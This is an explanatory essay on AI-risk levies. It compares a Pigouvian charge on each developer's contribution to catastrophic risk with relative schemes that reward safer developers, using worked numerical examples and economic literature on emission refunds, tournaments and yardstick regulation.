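# Rewarding the safest AI developer versus limiting total AI risk

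## What are the two ways of charging developers for AI risk?

A levy on AI risk is a payment that a government would collect from companies building advanced AI, based on how much danger their systems create for other people. The danger is a catastrophe in which, for example, people lose control of an AI system or someone uses one to make a biological weapon. Governments already tax tobacco and carbon emissions partly to discourage the harm they do. A levy on AI risk would extend the idea to a harm that has not happened and may never happen.

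A government could set such a levy in two ways. It could charge each developer for the risk that developer adds, whatever the others do. Or it could charge developers that are riskier than their peers and pay those that are safer. No government appears to do either yet, though some scholars have begun to propose taxes with AI safety in mind.

### Why developers bear only part of the harm

A company that causes a catastrophe can lose everything it owns, but its loss may be only a small part of the damage. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a catastrophe would wipe out a developer worth $100 billion and cost everyone else $1 trillion. By releasing its next model early, the developer would earn an extra $3 billion and raise the chance of the catastrophe by one percentage point. The added risk gives the developer an expected loss of $1 billion, so it still expects to gain $2 billion from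 the early release. Everyone else's expected loss is $10 billion, which the developer doesn't bear, so the world as a whole is $8 billion worse off in expectation.

Economists call this kind of cost an externality, because it falls on outsiders who aren't compensated and market prices don't include it. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued that a tax could correct the problem. If the government charges the developer $10 billion for the early release, the developer stands to lose $8 billion overall, the same as society, so it waits. A charge equal to the harm to outsiders is called a Pigouvian tax.

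*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of possible AI taxes, counts catastrophic risk among AI's externalities for a similar reason. Developers keep the gains from the most capable models, while the risk spreads across society and future generations, and developers don't account for the cost of that risk when they decide to release or scale up a model.

Some evidence suggests that developers behave as the theory predicts. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team in 2023 and disbanded the team less than a year later. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on power as on safety. The OpenAI case is a single episode, and the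 spending ratio doesn't by itself prove that companies underspend on safety, since nobody knows what the right ratio would be. The argument from incentives seems stronger than either piece of evidence.

A Pigouvian tax also allows a risky release whenever the developer gains more from it than the tax takes. If the early release were worth $15 billion instead of $3 billion, the developer would pay its $10 billion and go ahead, and on Pigou's reasoning it would be right to, because the gain exceeds the harm. That is easier to accept for factory smoke than for harm nobody can undo. Faivre and Cen also worry that a firm may treat the tax as a fee for carrying on. They think this matters most where money cannot reverse the damage, and they give unsafe AI development as one example.

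### Measuring what a developer adds

To charge for risk, a government needs a unit of it. The convenient one is hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe may occur, summed over a period such as a year. Two things determine how much hazard a developer adds. Its *risk rate*, written r, is the hazard it adds per unit of activity. Its *activity*, written a, is how much it trains and deploys and how fast it advances. Multiply them and the result is the developer's *contribution*:

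contribution = r × a

A developer can therefore be careful and still contribute a great deal, if it does enough. Adding up all developers' contributions gives the summed hazard H, and *total risk*, the probability of a catastrophe from all of them together, follows from it:

total risk = 1 − exp(−H)

Suppose firms A and B each have ten units of activity in a year, with risk rates of 0.001 and 0.003. Their contributions are 0.01 and 0.03, so H is 0.04 and total risk is 3.9%. Total risk is slightly below 4% because simple addition double-counts the possible years in which both firms would have caused a catastrophe. The difference is negligible here but grows with H. When H is 1, total risk is 63%, while simple addition would give 100%.

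The calculation assumes that the two firms' dangers are independent and that each firm's risk rate stays the same whatever the other does. In practice, a firm might take fewer precautions if a rival is close behind. Risk rates also can't be measured directly. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe inherently speculative, so either kind of levy would have to be based on estimates or on something easier to count.

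### One pair of firms, two charges

Suppose the government could measure all this and set the price of hazard equal to the harm to outsiders in the earlier example, which is $1 trillion per unit, or $10 billion for every 0.01.

Under a charge on contributions, firm A pays $10 billion and firm B pays $30 billion. Neither bill depends on the other firm.

A *relative levy* charges developers whose risk rate is above a *benchmark* and pays those whose rate is below it. Suppose the benchmark is the average of the two risk rates, 0.002. Firm A is 0.001 below it on each of ten units of activity, so it receives $10 billion. Firm B is 0.001 above it and pays $10 billion. Firm B's fee funds firm A's rebate, so economists call such a scheme a feebate.

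| | Firm A | Firm B | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rate | 0.001 | 0.003 | |
| Activity | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Contribution | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Charge on contribution | pays $10bn | pays $30bn | pay $40bn |
| Relative levy | receives $10bn | pays $10bn | pay nothing |

Both schemes give firm A, the safer firm, the same $20 billion advantage over firm B. But the industry as a whole pays $40 billion under the charge on contributions that it would keep under the relative levy. Whether that money affects anyone's behaviour, or only the treasury's balance, depends on how each firm's bill changes when the firm changes its own risk rate or activity.

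A cruder relative scheme, the *rank prize*, pays a developer for its place in a safety ranking, regardless of the size of the gap between developers' risk rates. Firm A would win the same prize if its risk rate were 0.0029.

Governments have instruments other than charges. One is a *threshold*, a fixed level of risk that no single developer or model may exceed. A draft federal bill from Anthropic contains something like a threshold. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could ask a judge to halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. As described there, the bill specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely.

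A *cap* is a fixed limit on developers' combined contributions to risk, or on a stand-in such as computing power. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a cap modelled on pollution control, but to promote efficiency, accessibility and sustainability rather than to limit catastrophic risk.

*Liability* makes a developer pay for harm after it has happened, through the courts. California has tightened it a little with a rule, in force since January 2026, that bars a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026).

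### Taxes that scholars have proposed for AI safety

*Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, a 2025 draft article by Eyal and Arbel, contains the most developed tax proposal aimed at AI safety. The proposal would rebuild the American research tax credit system around safety, with four parts: credits for safety research, credits for consumers who buy safe AI products, escalating tax penalties for developers that do not comply with safety standards, and redistribution of the penalty money.

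The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, explains how the parts would work. A developer would earn the research credit by spending on verifiable safety work, such as testing a model against deliberate attack or studying how it produces its outputs. The precedent is the Orphan Drug Tax Credit, which the United States introduced because treatments for rare diseases are seldom profitable. Buyers would get their credit for products that meet published standards, much as they do for electric cars. The penalties would include a surcharge for preventable safety risks, and the government would take back earlier tax benefits from a company whose systems later failed badly.

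Under Eyal and Arbel's "redistribution," the penalty money goes to public safety research, whereas in a feebate the riskier firms pay the safer ones. In Narotzki's account, the money goes to independent research and to better ways of measuring safety, with no mention of a rebate for firms that do better than their rivals. The scheme in the 2026 article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel likewise spends the money recovered from unsafe developers on public safety initiatives. A safe developer could gain from the scheme through the research credit or through customers who want the consumer credit. It would gain by spending money or meeting a standard, even if every rival were safer.

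The 2026 article is written for a government that sees AI as a race with China and ordinary regulation as a handicap for American firms. It presents tax incentives as having the advantage that they can "make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable." The credit may therefore lower a developer's risk rate, but it puts no price on the developer's activity. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* similarly favors tax credits, government purchasing and prestige for safe developers over mandates and penalties. Prestige depends at least partly on standing above one's peers, so this may be the closest that any of these proposals comes to a relative reward.

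Faivre and Cen discuss a wider range of taxes and recommend no single one. For the dangers of very large models, they consider a windfall tax on unusually high profits. This would raise money from the developers that gain most, but they point out that it would not price any particular harm at the margin. A developer that made its models safer would owe the same tax on the same profit. They also consider lower taxes for firms whose systems do well on published tests of safety, fairness or privacy, which would let a developer save money by improving its systems. These tests are again a public standard, however, and Faivre and Cen warn that firms may learn to pass them without much reducing the underlying risk.

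Other suggestions tax things that are easier to count. *AI Cap-and-Trade* mentions taxes on the electricity that data centres use, on the number of calculations each company runs, and on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies sell by the million. A tax on calculations would discourage activity, but it would charge firms A and B the same amount because they are equally active. Firm B could cut its risk rate to a third and its tax would not fall. Any tax on a proxy has some version of this problem. Taxing each firm's contribution to total risk would avoid it, but no one can measure that contribution.

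### What governments have adopted

Legislators have shown plenty of interest in taxing AI but very little in taxing its catastrophic risks. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists options that American policymakers have proposed, enacted or could adopt, from a water fee for data centres to a tax on layoffs. Judging by their titles, none of the 34 is a charge for the risk of catastrophe. The purposes he gives are revenue, fairness to communities near data centres, protection of jobs, and checks on speculation and corporate power. Among taxes that have passed, Faivre and Cen point to Virginia's tax on data centres' electricity use. It is apparently the first of its kind in the United States, and it applies to developers regardless of how safe they are.

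A list of American taxes can't rule out a risk levy in another country. *New taxes for digital platforms and wealthy residents* (2026), from the Ukrainian finance site Minfin, reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has proposed taxing the economic value that AI creates. This would not be a risk levy, because economic value is a poor guide to danger. The economy ministry opposes the idea, Chancellor Friedrich Merz is sceptical, and nobody has named a rate.

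American states that have legislated on catastrophic AI risk have mostly required disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The lawyer Jonathan Tam writes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, and that several bills in Congress would require audits and testing nationally but have not become law. Audits and incident reports could eventually provide the data needed to set a levy.

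A relative levy is thus still only an idea for AI, and the example of firms A and B gives a reason to be careful with it. If both firms double their activity next year and keep the same risk rates, the summed hazard rises to 0.08 and total risk to 7.7%, nearly twice what it was. Under the relative levy, firm A's rebate doubles to $20 billion, and the industry as a whole still pays nothing.

Paying the safer firm may also change how the firms compete. Using a theoretical model of competing AI developers, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen et al., 2023) found that subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, while subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm. A feebate would pay a slightly safer firm only a little, but a rank prize would pay it the full amount.

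## What does a relative levy reward, and what does it leave free?

How a firm responds to a relative levy depends on how much its bill would change if it made its models safer or trained more of them. The bill alone isn't enough to predict the response. Two relative levies can both charge firm B $10 billion and give it to firm A, yet differ in whether a safe developer gains or loses by growing.

Three designs illustrate the differences. In each formula, t is the price the government puts on hazard, r is a developer's risk rate, and a is its activity.

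- The *plain tax* is t × r × a. It is the charge on contributions from the example of firms A and B.
- The *rate levy* is t × (r − m) × a, where m is the mean risk rate. To find m, the government divides the summed hazard of all developers by their total activity, so busier developers count for more.
- The *contribution levy* is t × (r × a − k), where k is the mean contribution, or the summed hazard divided by the number of developers.

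Suppose three developers, X, Y and Z, have risk rates of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 percent and one unit of activity each. Their hazards sum to 2.4 percent. Because they are equally active, the mean rate and the mean contribution are both 0.8 percent. At the earlier hypothetical price of $10 billion per percentage point of hazard, the plain tax costs X $10 billion, Y $8 billion and Z $6 billion. Under either relative levy, X pays $2 billion, Y pays nothing and Z receives $2 billion.

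### Why the payments always cancel

Both relative levies amount to a plain tax that the government hands straight back to the industry. They differ in how it divides the money. Write H for the summed hazard, s for a developer's share of all activity and n for the number of developers. Then:

rate levy = t × r × a − s × t × H

contribution levy = t × r × a − (1/n) × t × H

The rate levy refunds its revenue in proportion to activity, so a developer with a third of the activity gets a third of the money. The contribution levy refunds an equal share to every developer. In both cases the shares add up to one, so the government keeps none of the revenue.

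Economists have studied the first of these refunds for decades, because Sweden introduced one in 1992. Large Swedish boilers and power plants pay a charge on their nitrogen oxide pollution and get the money back in proportion to the energy they produce. Coria and Mohlin (2017) describe this as a comparison with peers, in which plants dirtier than average make net payments to cleaner ones. The rate levy uses the same formula, with hazard in place of emissions and activity in place of energy.

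A government that collected the plain tax could divide its revenue by t to get the summed hazard. With either relative levy, the payments cancel, so revenue is zero whether the industry is nearly harmless or extremely dangerous. Nobody could work out total risk from the individual bills either. If X, Y and Z had risk rates of 10.0, 9.8 and 9.6 percent, they would pay and receive exactly what they do now, but total risk would be about 25% instead of 2.4%. The government would probably know the total from the estimates behind the bills, but it would have to announce it separately.

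### The reward for lowering the risk rate

Suppose Y improves its safeguards and cuts its risk rate from 0.8 to 0.6 percent. Under the plain tax, it saves $2 billion. Under the rate levy, its tax also falls by $2 billion, but so does the refund pool. Y receives a third of that pool, so its refund falls by $0.67 billion and it saves $1.33 billion overall.

In general, the reward for each unit of reduction in the risk rate is

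t × a × (1 − s)

Fischer (2003), in *Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues*, derived this expression for pollution charges. It implies that a monopolist would gain nothing by cleaning up, because it would get back every dollar it paid. Larger firms have weaker incentives than smaller ones. The Swedish scheme largely avoids this problem because it covers several industries, and when Fischer wrote, no producer received more than about 2% of the refunds. Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson (2006), in *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience*, also conclude that refunding gives firms essentially the same incentive to cut emissions as a tax, provided there are many producers.

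This proviso matters because only a few companies build the most advanced AI. A developer with half of all activity would get half the reward that the plain tax offers, and one with a tenth would get 90%. If there were two identical developers, the government could restore the full incentive by doubling t. If developers differ in size, no single value of t would do this for all of them. The largest developer would have the least incentive per unit of activity to lower its risk rate, even though that rate applies to the most activity.

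Fischer also modelled competition between two firms that have the same options for cutting emissions, but where one can produce more cheaply. The cheaper producer takes more of the market, which weakens its incentive to cut emissions, so it ends up with the higher emission rate. She found that the refunded charge leads to higher emission rates, more output and more total emissions than a scheme that sets the benchmark in advance, so that no firm can move it. Raising the charge until the average emission rates match still leaves output and total emissions higher.

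Competition can also slightly strengthen the incentive to be clean. When two identical firms commit to their emission rates before deciding how much to produce, a lower rate helps each firm win market share. In Fischer's model, this raises the effective incentive from one half of the charge to nine-sixteenths. She found the effect much harder to determine when firms differ.

### The charge for doing more

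A developer can also change its contribution by changing its activity, and here the rate levy departs much further from the plain tax. One more unit of activity costs a developer t × r in tax and earns it a refund of t × m. The extra unit also pulls the mean a little towards the developer's own risk rate. Putting these together, the charge for each extra unit of activity is

t × (1 − s) × (r − m)

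For a developer with an average risk rate, r equals m, so the charge is zero however much the developer grows. For a developer safer than average, the charge is negative, so the government in effect pays it to grow.

The contribution levy behaves differently. An extra unit of activity adds t × r to the developer's tax, and the developer gets 1/n of that back through its refund. The charge is therefore

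t × r × (1 − 1/n)

This is always positive. With three developers it is two-thirds of the plain tax, and with ten it is 90%.

The table gives the change in each developer's bill if it alone doubled its activity from one unit to two.

| | X doubles | Y doubles | Z doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard added | 1.0 points | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Plain tax | pays $10bn more | pays $8bn more | pays $6bn more |
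| Rate levy | pays $1bn more | no change | receives $1bn more |
| Contribution levy | pays $6.7bn more | pays $5.3bn more | $4bn worse off |

When Z doubles, the mean risk rate falls from 0.8 to 0.75 percent. Z is now 0.15 percentage points below the mean on two units, so the rate levy gives it $3 billion instead of $2 billion. The extra billion comes from X and Y, which each pay $0.5 billion more even though neither has changed. Z's doubling also adds hazard that costs outsiders an expected $6 billion.

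In the literature on pollution, this is called the lack of an output effect. A tax makes each unit of output more expensive, so people buy less of it and emissions fall further. Sterner and Höglund (2000), in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*, an earlier version of the 2006 article, show that a refund removes most of this effect. With many small firms, the refund lowers the cost of an extra unit of output by exactly what the average firm would have paid in tax on it. A 2022 IMF presentation on carbon feebates likewise says that they encourage every way of lowering emissions per unit, "though no demand response."

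*Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues* (Fischer, 2001) compares an ordinary emissions tax, set equal to the harm, with the same tax refunded in proportion to output. In a competitive industry, firms choose the same emission rate under both, and that rate is best for society. But with the refund, the product's price leaves out the harm from the remaining emissions, so customers buy too much and total emissions end up above the best level.

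### How much the missing charge matters

In both Fischer's model and Sterner and Höglund's, a rate levy still reduces total emissions compared with having no policy, though by less than a plain tax at the same price. The emission rate falls, and so does output, because cutting emissions costs money even when the tax is refunded. A developer that was already the safest before the levy might be an exception, because it would receive the subsidy without spending more on safety.

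Paying Z to grow could be good if Z took customers from X, because each unit of activity that moved from X to Z would reduce the summed hazard by 0.4 points. But Z's growth increases the summed hazard when it adds to everyone else's activity instead of replacing some of it, and the rate levy pays Z more for adding. If Z took over X's only unit, the mean would fall to 0.67 percent, much closer to Z's own rate, and Z would receive about $1.3 billion instead of the $3 billion it gets for adding a unit.

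Sterner and Höglund thought the missing output effect was unimportant for Swedish nitrogen oxides. A full tax would have been less than 10% of the cost of producing energy, and they estimated that it would have reduced output by only 2–3%. They expected most of the improvement to come from cleaner equipment. They were more worried about greenhouse gases, for which the output effect could be very important. In their view, the effect can be ignored when the charge is small relative to costs, customers don't respond much to price, and there are plenty of technical ways to pollute less.

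AI probably doesn't meet the first condition, at least if the government sets t near the expected harm. In the example, the plain tax on X would be $10 billion a year, a serious expense even for a large AI company. The last condition may matter more. If developers have few reliable ways to lower their risk rates, much of the reduction in hazard has to come from doing less, and the rate levy gives an average developer no reason to do less.

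A government could compensate by raising t, which would push risk rates down further. Fischer's 2001 paper suggests this can work but costs more, because firms have to use expensive cleanup methods when producing a little less would be cheaper. The regulator also has to forecast both the emission rate and output, including the extra output the refund encourages. Forecasting next year's AI activity seems considerably harder than forecasting electricity demand.

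All of these formulas assume that hazard is proportional to activity, which is roughly true of carbon dioxide but may not be true of AI. In a proposal written for an AI governance hackathon, Sammet and Wale would tax the training of large models according to their size and the amount of data they use. This tax is close to a plain charge on activity, with no comparison between developers. In their example, a model the size of the original ChatGPT would be taxed $1 billion, and a system that detects skin cancer would be taxed very little. A reader objected that a carbon tax works because a thousand motorists do a thousand times the harm of one, and doubted that catastrophic risk from AI adds up in the same way.

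If growth makes each unit of activity more dangerous, the rate levy does charge for some of the added hazard. If doubling its activity also raised Y's risk rate from 0.8 to 0.9 percent, Y would go from paying nothing to paying $1 billion. But the summed hazard would rise by one percentage point, and the plain tax would charge $10 billion for that increase.

### A year in which every developer becomes safer

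A year later, X, Y and Z have each halved their risk rates and quadrupled their activity.

| | X | Y | Z | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 risk rate | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% | |
| Year 1 activity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Year 1 contribution | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Year 1 rate levy | pays 0.2t | 0 | receives 0.2t | 0 |
| Year 2 risk rate | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% | |
| Year 2 activity | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
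| Year 2 contribution | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Year 2 rate levy | pays 0.4t | 0 | receives 0.4t | 0 |

Every developer is twice as safe per unit of activity, yet the summed hazard has doubled from 2.4 to 4.8 percent. Total risk has gone from 2.4% to 4.7%. Z's rebate has doubled as well, from 0.2t to 0.4t, or from $2 billion to $4 billion. The gap between Z and the mean has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.1 points, but Z now collects on four times as much activity. (A rank prize for the safest developer would have gone to Z in both years and stayed the same.)

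The levy may not have caused this growth, which could have come from new customers or cheaper computing. A plain tax wouldn't have stopped developers from growing if they gained more than they paid in extra tax. But it would have charged them for growing, raising the industry's bill from $24 billion to $48 billion.

Because the three developers are equally active in each year, the contribution levy would produce the same bills as the rate levy. The bills would differ if Z had halved its risk rate but kept its activity at one unit while X and Y grew as before. The summed hazard in the second year would then have been 3.9 percent instead of 4.8 percent. Under the rate levy, Z's rebate would have been $1.3 billion, which is $2.7 billion less than the $4 billion it would have received if it had grown too. Under the contribution levy, its rebate would have been $10 billion, which is $6 billion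 more than if it had grown.

A relative levy can restrain total risk if it is based on each developer's contribution to that risk. Such a levy charges each developer for most of the hazard its growth adds, even though the industry as a whole still pays nothing. A levy on risk rates can't restrain total risk, because it charges an average developer nothing for growing.

Research on refunds supports the distinction. *Intensity-Based Rebating of Emission Pricing Revenues* (Böhringer, Fischer and Rivers, 2022) compares several ways of returning carbon revenue to the firms that paid it. At a given carbon price, refunds in proportion to output do the least to reduce output and emissions. Lump-sum refunds, which a firm can't influence by its current behaviour, leave the full charge on output in place. The contribution levy comes close to a lump-sum refund, except that with few developers each one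 recovers a noticeable part of its own payment. *Refunded NOx-Emission Payments Scheme* (Amundsen and Heimvik, 2024) compares two refunding rules for nitrogen oxides. Both could achieve a planned path of reductions, and one could achieve the same results as the best possible tax without refunds.

### New entrants and padded figures

One weakness of the contribution levy is that it doesn't discourage new developers from joining. Suppose a fourth company enters in the first year with a contribution of 0.8 percent. The mean stays at 0.8 percent, so the newcomer pays nothing, even though the summed hazard has risen from 2.4 to 3.2 percent. Under the plain tax it would owe $8 billion. If the newcomer's contribution were only 0.4 percent, the mean would fall to 0.7 percent and the government would pay it $3 billion for entering.

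A company with no AI systems would do best, collecting $6 billion if it registered as a fourth developer. Existing developers could exploit the same flaw by splitting up. If X split into two companies that each contributed 0.5 percent, the mean would drop to 0.6 percent, and X's owners would receive $2 billion instead of paying $2 billion, even though their AI systems had not changed.

A government could prevent this by dividing the refund among existing developers in shares fixed in advance. A newcomer would then pay the full plain tax on its contribution. But it would compete against existing developers that get refunds, which is hard to defend if the newcomer is safer than they are.

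The rate levy isn't vulnerable to empty companies or splitting, because it pays nothing without activity and treats two half-sized developers like one large one. But an entrant with an average risk rate pays nothing, however large it is, and the refund rewards developers for padding their figures with harmless activity. A developer could run huge numbers of trivial tasks on a small, safe model to lower its average risk rate and collect a larger refund, without reducing the hazard from its most dangerous work.

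Fischer's 2001 paper describes something similar in the American programme that removed lead from petrol in the 1980s. Refineries that used less lead per gallon than the standard earned credits, which they could sell to refineries that used more. Small companies soon appeared that diluted leaded petrol with alcohol to earn credits they could sell. By the end of 1985, about 600 of these blenders were taking part in a programme designed for fewer than 200 refineries. Firms with high emissions, by contrast, have an incentive to stay out. When Sweden's charge applied only to plants producing at least 50 gigawatt-hours a year, several kept their boilers' output at 48 or 49 gigawatt-hours.

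The table shows the three designs, using the same symbols as before. An average developer has the mean risk rate m, and an average entrant has the same risk rate and contribution as existing developers.

| | Plain tax | Rate levy | Contribution levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's bill | t × r × a | t × (r − m) × a | t × (r × a − H/n) |
| All bills together | t × H | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for each unit cut from the risk rate | t × a | t × a × (1 − s) | t × a × (1 − 1/n) |
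| Charge for each extra unit of activity | t × r | t × (1 − s) × (r − m) | t × r × (1 − 1/n) |
| The same charge for an average developer | t × m | 0 | t × m × (1 − 1/n) |
| Bill for an average entrant | t × r × a | 0 | 0 |

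## Why compare developers with each other at all?

All the levy formulas depend on a developer's risk rate, which nobody can measure. Published guesses at the chance of an AI catastrophe range from a fraction of one percent to well over half. A government that chose a number from that range could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and so could every levy based on it.

Comparing developers avoids part of this problem. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to get help with a cyberattack from each developer's model, and X's model helps 100 times, Y's 80 times and Z's 60 times. Nobody can say how dangerous 100 of these failures are. But if a failure is equally dangerous whichever model it comes from, Z is the safest and X the least safe, however dangerous each failure is.

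A rank prize needs only this order, but the rate levy also needs the size of each developer's gap from the mean. If each failure adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk rate, X is 0.2 points above the mean and pays $2 billion, as in the earlier example. If each failure adds a tenth as much, X should pay $200 million. In either case, X fails 25% more often than average. The argument from ignorance therefore supports using ranks or ratios better than it supports the levies in the formulas.

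### A contest between two developers

The theory of paying by rank began with wages. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) asked why a company might triple a vice-president's salary on the day it makes him president, when his skills can't have tripled that day. They answered that the president's salary is a prize that makes all the vice-presidents work harder. In their model, two workers compete for two fixed prizes, and the one with the higher output wins the larger prize, however small the margin.

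The same model can describe two AI developers. Let e be the effort a developer puts into safety and C(e) the cost of that effort. Its score on a safety test is e plus a random error. The developer with the higher score receives W₁ and the other receives W₂. If P is a developer's chance of winning, its expected gain is

P × W₁ + (1 − P) × W₂ − C(e)

More effort raises P. The amount by which one more unit raises it is g, the probability density of the difference between the two errors, taken at the gap between the two developers' efforts. Each developer adds effort until the next unit would cost more than it brings in. If both have the same costs, they make the same effort, the gap is zero, and

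C′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

Here C′(e) is the cost of one more unit of effort, and g(0) reflects how often the errors are so close that a little extra effort would decide the winner. Suppose each error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. Then g(0) is about 0.056, so an extra point raises the chance of winning by about 5.6 percentage points. If the gap between the prizes is $10 billion, the extra point is worth about $560 million, and both developers keep improving until the next point would cost more than that.

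Only the gap between the prizes affects effort. A government could pay the winner $10 billion and the loser nothing, or pay the winner $5 billion and fine the loser $5 billion, and both developers would work equally hard on safety.

Lazear and Rosen show that a contest can produce the best level of effort for society if the gap between the prizes equals V/g(0), where V is the value to society of one more unit of effort. For AI, V depends on the same probabilities that ranking developers was supposed to avoid estimating. The right gap is about $0.9 billion if a point on the safety test is worth $50 million to society, and about $89 billion if a point is worth $5 billion. A government can pick the winner without knowing V, but it needs V to decide how large the prize should be.

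### Why a shared shock cancels

Contests are most useful when something affects both scores at once. Suppose hackers discover a new way around safeguards, and both developers' scores fall by 20 points. If u is the shared shock and ε is each developer's own error, the first developer wins when

e₁ + ε₁ + u > e₂ + ε₂ + u

A shock that shifts both developers' scores equally doesn't change which one wins or their incentive to make an effort. If the government instead paid each developer for reaching a fixed score, the shock could make both miss it despite careful work.

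Comparison also adds noise, because the difference between two scores includes the rival's luck. Suppose each developer's own error has a standard deviation of 5 points and the shock they share has a standard deviation of 20. A developer's own score then has a variance of 425, while the difference between the two scores has a variance of only 50. Without the shared shock, the variances would be 25 and 50, so the comparison would be the noisier measure. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, reach a similar result for many contestants who dislike risk. They find that the best separate contracts outperform the best tournament when there is no common shock, but the tournament does better when the common shock varies widely enough.

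In Lazear and Rosen's model, contestants who don't mind financial risk make the same effort whether they compete for a rank prize, are paid for their own output or try to beat a fixed standard. With such contestants, the only reason to use ranks is that ranks may be easier to observe. AI developers probably mind financial risk, at least when a fine could bankrupt them.

AI developers also seem to face large common shocks, since a new attack method or a jump in capabilities can affect all of them within months. A fixed standard would need frequent rewriting. Relative pay adjusts automatically to changes that affect everyone, which Nalebuff and Stiglitz list among its advantages in *Prizes and incentives*.

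### What a rival's result reveals

In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) writes that "competition per se is worthless" and shows that comparing people with each other is useful only because it helps reveal what each person did.

*Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a survey of later work, has a simple model that shows why. Suppose that a developer has a 60% chance of passing an audit if it takes care and a 30% chance if it doesn't, and that its rival takes care. The table applies the model to these invented figures, first with independent luck and then with luck that tends to affect both developers alike.

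| Result | Probability with care | Probability without care | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent luck: both pass | 36% | 18% | 2 |
| Independent luck: only the developer passes | 24% | 12% | 2 |
| Shared luck: both pass | 46% | 28% | 1.6 |
| Shared luck: only the developer passes | 14% | 2% | 7 |

When luck is independent, a pass is twice as likely with care as without it, whatever happens to the rival. The rival's result is no evidence of the developer's care, so tying payment to it only adds noise. When luck is shared, passing while the rival fails is seven times as likely with care as without it. This is much better evidence of care than passing an audit that everyone passes, so the government gets more effort for its money by rewarding it. Fleckinger and colleagues find that when good luck for one developer tends to be bad luck for the other, it is better to pay developers for succeeding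 together.

This supports comparing developers to find out which one took more care. But a government also wants to know how dangerous AI is. Developers share uncertainty about that too, so ranking them doesn't reduce it.

### Judging each firm against the others

Regulators of water and electricity companies have a similar problem. If a regulator bases a monopoly's prices on the company's own costs, the company has little reason to cut those costs, because its prices would fall too. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms. A firm then keeps what it saves, and in his model every firm cuts its costs by the amount that is best for society.

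He pointed out that Medicare already used a very similar scheme to pay hospitals by diagnosis. Fleckinger and colleagues give the later example of Britain's water regulator, Ofwat, which uses statistical models to benchmark each utility's price cap. *Yardstick Regulation*, from the Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation, notes that the technique also makes it matter less that companies know more about their costs than regulators do.

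Shleifer's idea solves one problem with the rate levy. Under that levy, Y kept only $1.33 billion of its $2 billion saving because its own improvement lowered the benchmark. Suppose each developer's benchmark is instead the average risk rate of the *other* developers. Y's benchmark is then the average of 1.0 and 0.6 percent, which is 0.8 percent both before and after Y improves, so Y keeps the full $2 billion. This works even with only two developers.

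But leaving a developer out of its own benchmark also increases the reward for growing. Z's benchmark would be 0.9 percent, so Z would receive $3 billion for one unit of activity and $6 billion for two. Under the original rate levy, doubling its activity raised its rebate by only $1 billion. If Z doubled its activity, X would still pay $3 billion and Y nothing, so the government would have to fund the other $3 billion of Z's rebate.

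Comparing contributions instead of risk rates avoids both difficulties. If each developer pays for the difference between its contribution and the average contribution of the others, Z ends up $6 billion worse off by doubling, which is the full harm it adds, and the bills still cancel out. A relative levy then gives each existing developer the same incentives as a plain tax, as long as the developers act separately.

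Shleifer's method also works for firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe, such as what their models are used for. Rank prizes work less well when developers differ. If one developer is 10 points ahead in the earlier contest, an extra point is worth only about $210 million to either of them, instead of $560 million, because it is less likely to change the result. Lazear and Rosen suggest a handicap, as in golf, but one large enough to make the contest close would often give the safety prize to the less safe developer.

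### When every developer becomes more dangerous

If next year's models were ten times riskier, total risk would rise from 2.4% to 21%, but Z would still win the same rank prize. A contest filters out shared risk just as it filters out bad luck that affects everyone. An employer can ignore such bad luck because it wants to know who worked hard. A government also has to decide whether the work should continue, and for that decision the danger all developers share may matter more than the differences between them.

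One reply is that a government could use a prize to encourage care and a separate limit to decide when developers must stop. This seems right, but it narrows the case for comparison, because setting the limit requires the kind of absolute judgement that a government can avoid by ranking developers. The government could at least keep the raw scores. If testers repeat the same 1,000 attempts every year and every model fails more often than the year before, that is a warning, even if nobody can convert the failure rates into a probability of catastrophe.

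### When developers relax together

In a contest between equals, each developer has a 50% chance of winning whether both work hard on safety or neither does. If both developers cut their safety spending by $1 billion each, they save that money and their expected prizes stay the same. Fleckinger and colleagues therefore describe relative pay as a prisoner's dilemma, since each contestant does better by working but both would be better off if neither did.

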